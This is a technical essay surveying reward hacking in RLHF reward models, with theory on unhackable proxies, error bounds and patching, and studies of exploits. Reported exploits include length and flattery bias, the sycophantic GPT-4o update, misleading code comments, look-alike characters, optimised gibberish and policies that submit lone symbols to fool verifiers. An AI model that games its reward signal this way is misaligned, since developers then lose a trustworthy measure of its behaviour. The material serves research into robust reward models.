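Hein and colleagues tried to fix this by filling half of each training batch with noise images and training the network to spread its probability evenly over the classes on them. In a stronger version, called adversarial confidence enhanced training, an attack first altered each noise image to make the network as confident as possible, changing each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The test used the same limit but ran the attack for 200 steps instead of the 40 used in training. The table gives the average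 confidence of the CIFAR-10 classifiers, which cannot fall below 10%.

| Training | Noise images | Attacked noise images | Photographs from CIFAR-100 | Error on CIFAR-10 test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.5% | 100% | 76.4% | 8.87% |
| With noise images | 10.0% | 98.5% | 76.1% | 8.87% |
| With attacked noise images | 10.0% | 11.2% | 76.4% | 8.44% |

Training on plain noise images made the network less confident on plain noise but had almost no effect on its confidence on noise modified by an attack, although on the simpler MNIST digits it was enough for both. Training on attacked noise worked well against the same type of attack and did not reduce accuracy. Neither method made the network less confident on CIFAR-100, a collection of real photographs whose classes differ from those of CIFAR-10. So the network learned to recognise noise, but it did not become less confident on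 unfamiliar images in general.

The stronger training also did not remove the effect that the theorem describes. It raised the median factor for CIFAR-10 from 8.1 to 45.3, and the factor stayed at 9.9 for a network trained to classify CIFAR-100. Hein and colleagues conclude that only a different architecture could solve the problem.

### What carries over to text

The theorem does not apply to a reward model for text, because a sentence cannot be multiplied by a number. Each token enters the network as one of a fixed list of vectors, and responses have a maximum length, so the number of possible inputs is finite and the score has a maximum. Language models also use attention and usually smooth activation functions, so they are not piecewise linear.

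Normalisation limits the output more firmly, because most language models rescale the activation vector to a standard size before the last layer. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* that layer normalisation, which rescales each input's activations separately, keeps a classifier's outputs bounded and so limits its confidence. Batch normalisation doesn't guarantee this, because it rescales by averages taken from the training data, and an input far from those data can still produce huge activations.

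A bounded score can still be far too high. Suppose the final scoring layer takes 4,096 activations with a root-mean-square of 1, so the activation vector has length 64. If the layer's weight vector has length 1, the score can lie anywhere between −64 and 64. An activation vector pointing in a random direction would typically have a score of magnitude about 1, because most of the terms cancel. The largest possible score is greater than the typical one by a factor of the square root of the number of dimensions, as in the linear example. Experiments are needed to determine whether any string of tokens produces activations so well aligned with the scoring weights.

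The reason behind Hein and colleagues' theorem also applies to reward models. Training fits the outputs where there are data, and the architecture determines the rest. Their experiment on images moved back into the permitted range also suggests that bounding the inputs offers little protection by itself, though images differ from text and the researchers reached those points by a route that text doesn't allow.

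### Average error and the error that optimisation finds

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy on held-out preference pairs from the same source as the training pairs, which measures average error on the kind of responses that labellers saw. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes reward hacking as a move away from that distribution, which goes further the more strongly developers optimise. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) therefore evaluates a reward model by the true reward of the policy trained with it, rather than by its prediction error on the original responses. More pairs from the initial policy may not solve the problem. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that parameters fitted to that policy's responses are an inconsistent estimate for the updated policy,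 meaning that they need not approach the right values however many pairs are used.

Huang and colleagues put a number on the gap between the two kinds of error. They write $r^\star$ for the gold reward and $\hat r$ for the reward model's score, and measure the average squared error over responses from the reference model:

$$\varepsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[(\hat r(x,y)-r^\star(x,y))^2\big].$$

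They also need a measure of how far another policy $\pi$ has moved towards responses that the reference model rarely produces:

$$C^\pi = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

This equals 1 if the two policies are the same. It equals a million if $\pi$ gives only responses that together make up a millionth of the reference model's output, and keeps their relative proportions the same.

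By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the reward model's average error on the responses of $\pi$ is at most $\sqrt{C^\pi\varepsilon^2}$. So a small $\varepsilon$ keeps the average error small as long as the policy stays close to the reference. Unlike reinforcement learning, which has no built-in limit on $C^\pi$, best-of-n sampling keeps it at or below n, because it can make a response at most n times as probable as before. For example, if the root-mean-square error is 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, the average error after best-of-1,000 sampling is at most about 0.03.

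In the other direction, Huang and colleagues prove that nothing much better is possible in general. For any method of choosing responses that relies on sampling from the reference model and reading the scores, and any $C^\star$ from 16 up to the largest value the reference model allows, there are a gold reward and a reward model with average squared error $\varepsilon^2$ such that the method falls short of some policy with $C^\pi \le C^\star$ by at least

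$$\tfrac14\sqrt{C^\star\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

An example with two possible worlds shows why no method can avoid this problem. In both, the reference model usually gives responses worth 0.5, which the reward model scores correctly. Once in a million samples it gives an unusual response, which the reward model scores as 1. These unusual responses are worth 1 in the first world and 0 in the second. The reward model is identical in both worlds, so any method must treat the unusual responses the same way in both. Always picking them loses 0.5 in the second world, always avoiding them loses 0.5 in the first, and picking them with probability one half loses 0.25 on average in each. In the second world the reward model's average squared error is only one in a million, so held-out data would rarely reveal it. The formula also gives a loss of 0.25 when $C^\star$ is a million.

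The proposition shows that some reward models with a small average error fail this badly, so a small average error alone cannot guarantee against this. It does not show how often training produces such a model. In a real network, the errors might be spread evenly, or they might lie where no optimiser reaches.

The choice of error measure is also disputed. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) objects that multiplying every score by ten changes the squared error but not which response best-of-n sampling selects. The paper instead measures error by how often the reward model gets pairwise comparisons right, and finds best-of-n sampling optimal where Huang and colleagues had found it suboptimal. Both papers find that a large enough n leads to reward hacking, so the danger from rare, overrated responses remains. They disagree about how well best-of-n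 sampling performs at its best setting.

### Unhackable proxies

A stronger kind of guarantee would be that a higher proxy reward never goes with a lower true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, studied when this can hold. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the average gold reward of a policy and $J_2(\pi)$ its average proxy reward, which in RLHF is the reward model's score. The two rewards are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

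$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1 point, but the proxy gives 1 point each for the attic and bedroom and none for the kitchen. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, this proxy is unhackable, because any plan it ranks higher cleans at least one more of the attic and bedroom, which makes up for a dirty kitchen. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen.

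The proxy is no longer harmless once the robot may act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, and does so half the time, while another always cleans only the kitchen. The proxy gives the first policy 0.5 and the second 0, but their true values are 0.5 and 1, so it ranks the worse policy higher.

Skalse and colleagues call two rewards unhackable if no change of policy raises one while lowering the other. They prove that when a set of policies contains an open set, two rewards can be unhackable on it only if they rank all its policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same value. Containing an open set means roughly that the set includes some policy together with every sufficiently small change to its probabilities. The sets of nearly optimal and nearly deterministic policies also contain open sets, so the result still holds when only those policies are considered.

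For a policy that gives one response per prompt, ranking all policies in the same order requires

$$\hat r(x,y) = a\,r^\star(x,y) + b(x), \qquad a>0.$$

To be unhackable, the reward model would have to match the gold reward on all $10^{10{,}460}$ possible responses, apart from a common scale and an offset for each prompt. Scoring a single response wrongly is enough to make it hackable.

The proof relies on the fact that average reward is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each situation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) reaches the same conclusion without using this fact. It compares the gradients of $J_1$ and $J_2$, which are the directions in which small changes to the policy raise each value fastest. If the gradients point in different directions at some policy, some small change to that policy raises one value and lowers the other. If they point the same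 way throughout an open set of policies, the two values must rank all policies alike. The theorem of Skalse and colleagues follows as a special case.

This result depends mostly on the policy set containing an open set, a condition that a language model doesn't strictly satisfy. Its billions of parameters can't produce every possible assignment of probabilities to $10^{10{,}460}$ responses, so the policies it can represent form a thin surface that contains no open set. Skalse and colleagues show by example that some infinite sets of this kind allow unhackable proxies and others don't. But the gradient argument suggests that the surface offers little safety, because the argument applies equally to small changes in the parameters. To escape it, two different rewards would need gradients that point in the same direction at every setting of the parameters.

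For a finite set of policies, Skalse and colleagues found that an unhackable proxy always exists that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. The 2026 paper corrects this slightly, adding that the policies must not all lie on one straight line when each is written as a list of how often it takes each action in each situation. The proof starts from the true reward, changes it gradually towards its opposite, and stops at the first point where two policies of different value come out equal. The resulting proxy ranks the policies as the true reward does, except that it ties a few that differ in true value. This proves that such a proxy exists, but not that a reward model fitted to preference pairs will be one.

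*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition "clearly too restrictive", because it classes as hackable every proxy that isn't a rescaled copy of the true reward. Skalse and colleagues concede much of this. Their definition gives a tiny reversal the same weight as a disastrous one. It also counts policies that the proxy wrongly rates low, which matter less because optimisation is unlikely to find them. They stress that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking, and in 2022 they wrote that developers had usually been able to avoid it with some care. The theorem is best read narrowly, as showing that no property of a reward model short of a perfect match rules out every exploit for every policy.

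A guarantee that tolerates small reversals is easier to obtain. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* derives one for world models, which predict the results of an agent's actions and let it plan without trying them. The paper shows that imperfect world models are exploitable on rich policy sets just as imperfect rewards are, and finds no general exception for finite sets. It then asks when a world model and reality can disagree about two policies by more than $\varepsilon$ in each direction. Let $\delta$ be the largest difference, over all situations and actions, between the predicted and the true probabilities of what happens next. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, such a disagreement is impossible if the planning horizon is at most

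$$H(\varepsilon,\delta)=\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

For a horizon of 100 steps and $\delta = 0.001$, this rules out reversals larger than about 9 points out of a possible 100.

A corresponding guarantee holds for reward models. If $\hat r$ is within $c$ of the gold reward on every response, then each policy's average score is within $c$ of its average gold reward, and the difference between two policies' average scores is within $2c$ of the difference between their average gold rewards. But $c$ is the largest error on any response, which tests on sampled responses cannot measure. In the linear example, $c$ is 8.0, while the typical error on an ordinary response is 0.32.

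## Exploits found in current reward models

Researchers have searched for and found many responses that reward models score far too highly. The known cases range from answers a careful reader might also like to strings of text nobody would accept.

### Long and flattering answers

Reward models tend to favour long answers. Zhang and colleagues cite three studies from 2023 and 2024 that found higher scores for overly long responses, whatever their quality. Other work they cite, including a 2023 paper by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, reports the same for flattery. If labellers usually choose the more thorough answer, which tends to be longer, the reward model can lower its loss by rewarding length itself. A policy can then raise its score by restating the question and adding an unnecessary summary.

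It is often unclear whether such answers count as exploits. Zhang and colleagues point out that a longer and more flattering response may seem more helpful even to a careful reader, so the error may be in the labels.

The same doubt applies to the best-known case from deployment, the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that its changes, taken together, weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed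 the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

Changing how reward signals are weighted can make a flattering answer outscore an honest one, even if no network makes a mistake. Suppose the honest answer gets 2 points from the primary signal and none from user ratings, while the flattering one gets 0 and 3. With weights of 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.2 on user ratings, the honest answer wins by 1.6 to 0.6. With weights of 0.5 each, the flattering answer wins by 1.5 to 1.

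OpenAI does not say whether either signal came from a trained reward model, so its account doesn't establish that a network was fooled. The ratings may have reflected users' reactions accurately. In a small trial before release, users seemed to like the new model, and OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of OpenAI's pre-release evaluations measured sycophancy. The case shows that training on a reasonable measure of approval can produce behaviour the developer rejects, but it is weak evidence about adversarial inputs.

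### Small changes that reverse a ranking

An error is easier to attribute to the reward model when an edit that should not matter changes which of two responses it ranks higher. RewardBench, a public benchmark, pairs a better and a worse response to each prompt and counts how often a reward model ranks the better one higher. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered these texts in 28 ways and tested ten models that ranked near the top of RewardBench in December 2024. Seven of the models return a score, and the other three are language models that read both responses and name the better one.

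The table gives the results of all 28 changes for one reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy. The starting accuracy varies because some changes apply only to some prompts.

| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Ten quotation marks on each side of the prompt and responses | 91% | 92% |
| Spaces around punctuation marks | 92% | 91% |
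| A random Twitter handle or web address at the end (2 changes) | 92% | 89–90% |
| Empty phrases such as "and true is true" at the end | 92% | 85% |
| The better response pasted above or below the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it (2) | 91% | 82–83% |
| The prompt in a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 or 2 places (2) | 91% | 60–66% |
| Paraphrase, translation into Spanish and back, or conversion to speech and back (3) | 90–91% | 75–77% |
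| Look-alike characters from other alphabets | 90% | 59% |
| Typing errors (5) | 91% | 84–88% |
| One word deleted | 91% | 89% |
| Python code shortened without changing what it does | 93% | 91% |
| Comment "bad" on each line of the better code, "good" on the worse | 93% | 22% |
| Comment "bad" on each line of both | 93% | 93% |
| The other response's code added where it never runs | 93% | 15% |
| Answer formats swapped in mathematics | 95% | 73% |
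| Jailbreak prompts, written to make chatbots ignore their safety rules (4) | 91% | 87–95% |

The mathematics result comes from an accidental formatting difference in RewardBench. Every correct solution had its final answer in a box, and every wrong one had it under a heading, so a reward model could score well by preferring boxes. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, this model's accuracy fell from above 95% to 73%. A model that used only the format would have fallen to about 5%, so this one must also have used the content. The swap affected other models less. A 70-billion-parameter judge from the same developer fell from 97% to 83%, and InternLM2, with 20 billion parameters, did not fall.

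Misleading comments in code lowered accuracy more. Eight of the ten models dropped below 50%, one of them to 10%, though comments don't affect what a program does. Marking both responses "bad" left the Skywork model's accuracy unchanged, so the contrast between "good" and "bad" misled it. A policy in training could learn to exploit this by praising its own code in the comments.

Not all 28 changes are harmless. Converting text to speech and back turned "Dolphin and shark" into "Dolphin in Shark", which is a worse answer, so some of the lost accuracy may come from answers that did get worse. Replacing characters with look-alikes is a cleaner test, because the text looks the same to a person, and it cut this model's accuracy to 59%.

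The scoring model with the highest accuracy on the original texts also lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes. Wu and colleagues designed the changes by hand, without tailoring them to any model, and expect attacks trained against a particular model to do more harm.

They then tried to make a reward model more consistent. A language model paraphrased each training response $y$ into a new version $\tilde y$, and the loss penalised any difference between the two scores:

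$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2+\alpha\,\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2 .$$

Here $s$ is the score in the training data, and $\alpha$, usually 10, sets the strength of the penalty. This training set contained general conversations, so it had no examples written for the safety, coding or mathematics parts of the test. Each cell in the next table gives the ordinary model's result first and the regularised model's second.

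| Part of the benchmark | Accuracy on original texts | Accuracy on altered texts | Points lost to changes other than paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6%, 90.5% | 78.3%, 82.6% | 15.9, 8.3 |
| Harder chat | 70.6%, 66.4% | 54.1%, 57.7% | 17.1, 8.9 |
| Safety | 84.6%, 78.9% | 75.3%, 73.1% | 9.1, 5.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6%, 84.9% | 65.9%, 69.1% | 21.9, 16.6 |

The training carried over to changes the model had never seen, reducing the loss of accuracy by 24% to 48%. But part of that reduction arises because the regularised model was less accurate than the ordinary model on unaltered texts. On altered texts, it was only 3 to 4 points more accurate in three parts of the benchmark, and it was 2 points less accurate on safety. Adding the paraphrases as extra training examples, with the original scores, helped less.

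Wu and colleagues also used both reward models to pick the best of 64 responses. A language model judge preferred the regularised model's choices in up to 59% of comparisons. Picking from 64 samples is mild optimisation, so the result is weak evidence about a policy that trains against the model for thousands of steps.

### Gibberish that outscores good answers

There is no doubt how labellers would judge gibberish. Bukharin and colleagues had already used reinforcement learning to find exploits, with a method called Adv-RM, but they searched only readable text. Zhang and colleagues removed that limit by training a language model with reinforcement learning and using a fixed substitution to replace its tokens with others before passing them to the reward model. The reward model's input was therefore no longer language, and the search could explore sequences that a language model would hardly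 ever write. The attack needed only the reward model's scores, not its weights.

They used two kinds of substitution against two reward models, one built on Llama and one on Qwen. They report that the Llama model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, ranked first on RewardBench 2. The test covered 100 prompts with eight outputs each. "Wins" is the share of outputs that scored above GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

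| Text scored | Llama model: mean score | Wins | Qwen model: mean score | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | +17.48 | – | +8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| Optimised gibberish, tokens read with another model's vocabulary | +33.64 | 97.6% | +16.86 | 97.9% |
| Optimised gibberish, shuffled vocabulary | +43.78 | 100% | +14.81 | 92.9% |

One prompt was a request for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The winning output mixed repeated names from program code with fragments of several languages. It scored 43.75, while GPT-5's story scored 30.63. In the shuffled setting, the average gap was 26.3 points, which under the Bradley–Terry formula would mean that labellers prefer the real answer only about once in 260 billion comparisons.

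The reward model scored random strings far below real answers, so it does not simply give high scores to anything unfamiliar. Before training, the attack's substituted text did even worse in the shuffled setting, with an average score of −18.15 and a 1.1% win rate. Most strange inputs therefore already score badly, and the high-scoring ones are rare enough that finding them takes a search guided by the score. Adding random strings to the training data as rejected examples would mostly repeat what the reward model has already learned.

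Even if none of 800 random strings beats the reference, the true share of random strings that do could still be as high as about 0.4%. On the Qwen model, 1% of random strings beat the reference, perhaps on prompts where GPT-5's answer scored poorly.

Length also affected the score in the borrowed-vocabulary attack on the Llama model, the only setting where Zhang and colleagues tested it. They cut the gibberish off at intervals of 256 tokens and scored the text at each length. The shortest versions scored below zero, and all versions up to 1,792 tokens scored below the GPT-5 average. Between 1,792 and 2,048 tokens, the mean score jumped from about +7 to above +30.

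Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that the high score depends on the sequence's length, but it may depend on the ending instead. Reward models typically compute the score at the last token, and the attack received scores only for complete outputs, so its training did not favour pieces that stop in the middle. Attaching the last 256 tokens to a shorter piece would help distinguish the two explanations.

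The study shows that such inputs exist and that ordinary reinforcement learning updates can find them, but not that ordinary training would reach them. The substitution started the search among gibberish, whereas a normal policy starts from fluent text, and Zhang and colleagues switched off the KL penalty.

### Models that check final answers

A policy trained on mathematics problems with known solutions did drift from ordinary answers to gibberish on its own. Programs with fixed rules can check final answers in such training. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that more than 99% of the answers these programs accepted were right, but that they also rejected 14% of correct answers on average, often because the answer was in a different format. Huang and Zeng's team therefore passed rejected answers to a language model, called a verifier, which was also given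 the correct solution.

An untrained verifier raised the policy's average score on mathematics benchmarks from 55.0 to 57.3. The researchers then trained the verifier on examples of checking. On the cases that the rules had rejected, this raised the share of correct answers it recognised from 49% to 62% and reduced its false acceptances relative to true ones. Yet the best policy trained with this verifier reached only 55.6. After about 450 training iterations, the reward rose sharply while scores from GPT-4o, which stood in for the gold reward, fell. The policy had learned to submit a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or a long run of meaningless text.

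The team tried 13 types of fake answer on a range of verifiers, using 471 problems, to see how common this weakness was. Empty symbols fooled the trained verifier 29.5% of the time and its untrained version 23.6%. Prefixes claiming the answer was correct fooled the trained verifier 35.0% of the time and the untrained version 21.7%. Training had made the verifier more accurate on ordinary answers but easier to fool. Zhang and colleagues cite similar work in which a colon or the word "Solution" won high scores from language models acting as judges.

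The untrained verifier was therefore vulnerable too, although the policy had not exploited it during training. Huang and colleagues suspect that the policy was too weak to find the exploit. If so, a training run without reward hacking is poor evidence that the verifier is robust, because a stronger policy might find one.

Larger verifiers did better on average, but not consistently. Fake answers fooled the general-purpose Qwen2.5-72B 1.2% of the time and the math-specialized version of the same size 12.0% of the time. The paper calls all verifiers that write out their reasoning highly vulnerable, which seems too strong given the 1.2% figure.

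Verifiers that return a verdict without writing out any reasoning were the most robust. One such verifier, xVerify-3B, accepted at most 1.1% of the fake answers in each of six main categories. When a policy was trained against it, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's judgement throughout. Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives an attacker more text to manipulate. That is plausible, but xVerify also had different training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. The only search for exploits tailored to xVerify was that single training run.

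### Models that score reasoning steps

A process reward model scores each step of a solution rather than just the result, so developers use it to give a policy more detailed feedback. Several tests in 2026 found weaknesses in these models. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that they often give high scores to steps that are plausible but wrong. It attributes this partly to the training labels, most of which mark steps as correct because even a failed solution usually contains many correct steps before its first serious error.

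Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested two reward models with 7 billion parameters, one from Skywork and one from Qwen. Rephrasing a solution or making it wordier hardly affected either model, changing the average score by 0.03 or less on a scale from 0 to 1. But deleting the question lowered the Qwen model's score by only 0.07, so it often scored a solution highly even when the question was missing.

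The paper concludes that these models detect fluent text rather than verify reasoning, but its results are more mixed. When the numbers in a question changed and the solution stayed the same, the Qwen model's score fell by 0.85, whereas a pure fluency detector would have given about the same score.

Adding whole steps can matter more than adding words. Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, altered 4,687 solutions in ways meant to leave their correctness unchanged. If the overall score is the average over $k$ steps with mean $\bar r$, then adding $m$ steps with mean $\bar r_{\text{new}}$ changes it by

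$$\frac{m}{k+m}\,(\bar r_{\text{new}}-\bar r).$$

A policy can raise a five-step solution's average score from 0.6 to 0.75 by adding five restatements that score 0.9 each. Such padding raised the same Qwen model's score by more than 10% in 47.6% of cases. Tiwari and colleagues had used that model's lowest step score, which extra steps cannot raise unless they change the scores of other steps. This may explain why the two papers disagree.

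Other models were vulnerable to reordering steps that did not depend on each other. This raised the score by more than 10% in 32.8% of cases for Math-Shepherd, an older model, and in 30.2% for a Skywork model. For Math-Shepherd, the correlation between score and correctness fell from 0.38 to 0.23. Invalid solutions may explain some of that fall, because human checkers judged 11.3% of a sample of reordered solutions invalid, and they could not check every solution. Words such as "clearly" had smaller effects.

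Shihab and colleagues also tried three simple defences on Math-Shepherd. Flagging solutions with unusual scores caught almost none of the altered solutions, because they scored within the ordinary range. The best defence, which combined the reward model with a second language model, detected only a modest share of them.

Tiwari and colleagues found larger failures by using gradients to search for 100 tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions to competition problems. On a Skywork model with 1.5 billion parameters, the tokens they found raised the average score of eight solutions to unseen problems from 0.31 to 0.92. Many of the tokens were connecting words such as "Therefore". The same search added only 0.06 on the 7-billion-parameter Skywork model and failed on the Qwen model.

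They then trained a small policy against two of the models. With the smaller Skywork model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. On new problems, training raised the average score of the policy's solutions from 0.25 to 0.64. Rephrasing those solutions cut the average to 0.47, so about 43% of the gain came from wording. The policy may have been too weak to solve such problems at all, which would leave style as the easiest thing to improve.

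The Qwen model had resisted the token search, but within 100 training steps the policy reached a reward of 1.0 with an accuracy of zero. It did so by writing only an opening sentence that promised to solve the problem step by step. This may not be an exploit in the strict sense, because the Qwen model's developers trained it to find the first wrong step, and the sentence contains no mistake. A careful labeller would have agreed with the score, and the fault lay in using an error detector as a reward for solving problems.

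## Why penalised examples do not close the space of exploits

Developers can patch a reward model by adding a discovered exploit to the preference data as a rejected response and retraining. The argument that patching always leaves some exploits in place has four premises:

1. Developers can find and label only finitely many exploits.
2. A penalised example lowers the score of another exploit only if the network generalises from one to the other.
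3. Exploits are numerous and differ in kind.
4. The optimiser searches the corrected reward model, not the old one.

With the labels and computing power available to developers, it is plausible that every round of patching leaves some exploit that their optimiser can reach. Unlimited labelling would eventually remove every exploit, because the number of possible responses is finite. But the risk under practical limits is enough to make patching unsafe as the only defence.

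### Objections to the premises

Some exploits can be labelled without human judgement. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 penalised pairs per round this way. Their program paired each response from an attacking policy with an ordinary response and marked the ordinary one as preferred. To make sure that the attacking response really was worse, they kept only those that the target model scored above average and a second reward model scored much lower. This filter excludes any exploit that fools both models. Automatic labelling therefore covers only exploits that some available judge already rejects. The rest still need careful human attention, which limits how many can be labelled.

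The premise about generalisation is close to a definition. Suppose one small training step of size $\eta$ lowers the score of an exploit $e$. The score of any other response $y$ then changes by roughly

$$\Delta r(y)\approx-\eta\,\nabla_\theta r(y)\cdot\nabla_\theta r(e),$$

where $\nabla_\theta r$ is the gradient of a response's score with respect to the network's weights. If the two gradients point in similar directions, $y$ loses score too. If they are perpendicular, nothing happens to $y$, and if they point in opposite directions, $y$ gains.

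Neural networks generalise well from examples, so retraining on penalised exploits may also protect a reward model against many exploits it was not trained on. How far this protection extends has to be measured case by case. Training on paraphrases made the reward model of Wu and colleagues more consistent under changes it was not trained on, but the CIFAR-10 classifier that Hein and colleagues trained on plain noise images was still fooled by adversarially altered noise.

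Bukharin and colleagues found a different weakness in each of three leading reward models. One gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to responses without punctuation. Attacks on one model worked weakly or not at all on the others. This shows variety between reward models, but the argument depends on variety within a single model. That variety is better measured by how many independent ways the model can be wrong than by how many exploits it has, because a billion strings of gibberish may share one cause and lose their high scores together.

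Developers patch a reward model in order to train against it, so it is hard to deny that the optimiser searches the corrected model. It is less certain that the optimiser will find an exploit that survives the patch, because a policy starts from fluent text and trains for a limited time. In mathematics experiments by Huang and Zeng's team, the untrained verifier accepted many fake answers, but the policy never learned to submit them.

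*Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) proves that limits on an attacker's computing power can, in principle, protect a classifier. It constructs classification problems in which adversarial examples exist for many inputs, but an attacker with bounded computing power finds them for far fewer. It also proves a converse, that any substantial protection of this kind implies the existence of computationally hard problems. Ordinary reward model training doesn't build in such hardness, and Zhang and colleagues found their gibberish using standard reinforcement learning and only the reward model's scores. A sufficiently strong optimiser will therefore probably find a surviving exploit, though weaker ones may not.

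### The linear example after patching

The linear reward model with 1,000 irrelevant features shows what one patch does. Its best exploit sets each feature $q_i$ to the sign of the mistaken weight $w_i$ and scores about 8.0, while the best honest response scores 2. Suppose developers label this exploit with its gold reward of 0, and training makes the smallest change to the weights that fits the label. That change is

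$$w_i' = w_i-\frac{8.0}{1000}\,q_i = \mathrm{sign}(w_i)\,\big(|w_i|-0.0080\big).$$

Every weight moves by the same amount, 0.0080, against its own sign. About 425 of the weights were larger than this and keep their sign. The other 575 were smaller, so they overshoot zero and come out with the opposite sign. The search now sets each feature to the sign of its new weight, and the resulting exploit scores

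$$\sum_i\big|\,|w_i|-0.0080\,\big|\approx 4.8.$$

That is well below 8.0 but still far above the honest best of 2. The patch also raised this second exploit's score by 1.2, from about 3.6 under the old weights, because the two exploits differ in more features than they share.

Before the patch, roughly $10^{291}$ of the $10^{301}$ possible feature patterns had no helpfulness yet scored higher than the best honest response. After the patch, more than $10^{270}$ still do.

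Despite these enormous numbers, patching a linear model does eventually work, and it may work quickly. If developers label the second exploit as well and the model fits both labels, the best remaining exploit scores about 2.7. After a third label it scores about 1.6, which is less than the best honest response. Scores fall this fast because each labelled exploit constrains all 1,000 weights at once. Even badly chosen examples would determine every weight exactly if 1,000 of them were linearly independent, since they would give 1,000 equations for 1,000 unknowns.

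Whether retraining finishes this quickly depends on exact labels and on a search that finds the worst exploit each time. A preference pair is less informative than an exact label because it specifies only that the exploit should score below its partner, not by how much. Suppose training pushes the first exploit's score down to −8 instead of 0. Every weight then moves by 0.0160, most of them overshoot, and the next exploit scores about 8.9, higher than the first one did originally.

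### What differs in a deep network

A feature's weight in the linear model has the same effect in every response, so an error in that weight shows up wherever the feature does. In a deep network, the effect of a feature depends on the rest of the input, so a correction in one region of input space may not fix errors in another.

A single ReLU unit is enough to show why penalised examples can constrain a nonlinear model much less than a linear one. Let the input $x$ be a vector of length 1 in 1,000 dimensions, and let the unit output $\max(0,\,v\cdot x-0.5)$ for some direction $v$, also of length 1. The unit outputs zero unless $x$ lies within 60 degrees of $v$. In 1,000 dimensions, the region within 60 degrees of a direction covers less than one part in $10^{62}$ of the sphere, so there are more than $10^{60}$ directions of which no two lie within 60 degrees of each other. Suppose the true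 reward is zero everywhere, but the fitted model contains one such unit. A label of zero at one of these directions rules out a unit pointing there, but the unit could still point in any of the others. On the same inputs, 1,000 well-chosen labels would fully determine a linear function.

Learning theorists measure this with the eluder dimension, which Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy introduced. Li, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Eluder Dimension*, use a version that fits patching closely. Let $f^\star$ be the true function and $\varepsilon$ the size of error that matters. The definition asks for the longest sequence of inputs $x_1,\dots,x_m$ and candidate functions $f_1,\dots,f_m$ such that, for every $i$,

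$$|f_i(x_i)-f^\star(x_i)|>\varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{j<i}\big(f_i(x_j)-f^\star(x_j)\big)^2\le\varepsilon^2.$$

For patching, $f^\star$ is the gold reward, $x_i$ is the exploit found in round $i$, and $f_i$ is the reward model at the start of that round. This model fits all the earlier exploits but is wrong about $x_i$. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest such sequence over all error sizes of at least $\varepsilon$, so it is the largest number of rounds that patching could need, provided the network can represent the gold reward.

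The eluder dimension of linear functions of $d$ features is about $d$, up to a logarithmic factor. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) extends this result to linear rewards with an unknown constant added, which is relevant because comparisons do not determine that constant. Li and colleagues proved that the eluder dimension can be exponential in $d$ for functions built with a ReLU. Dong, Yang and Ma independently proved the same in *Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

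This is a worst case over both exploits and models, but training doesn't pick the worst model that fits the data. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) calls the measure potentially "overly pessimistic" and shows that a different algorithm does better on a single ReLU unit. *Stochastic Bandits with ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) gives an algorithm for rewards with a one-layer ReLU structure. Its total shortfall from the best choice grows only as the square root of the number of trials, up to logarithmic factors. The paper leaves deeper networks as an open problem.

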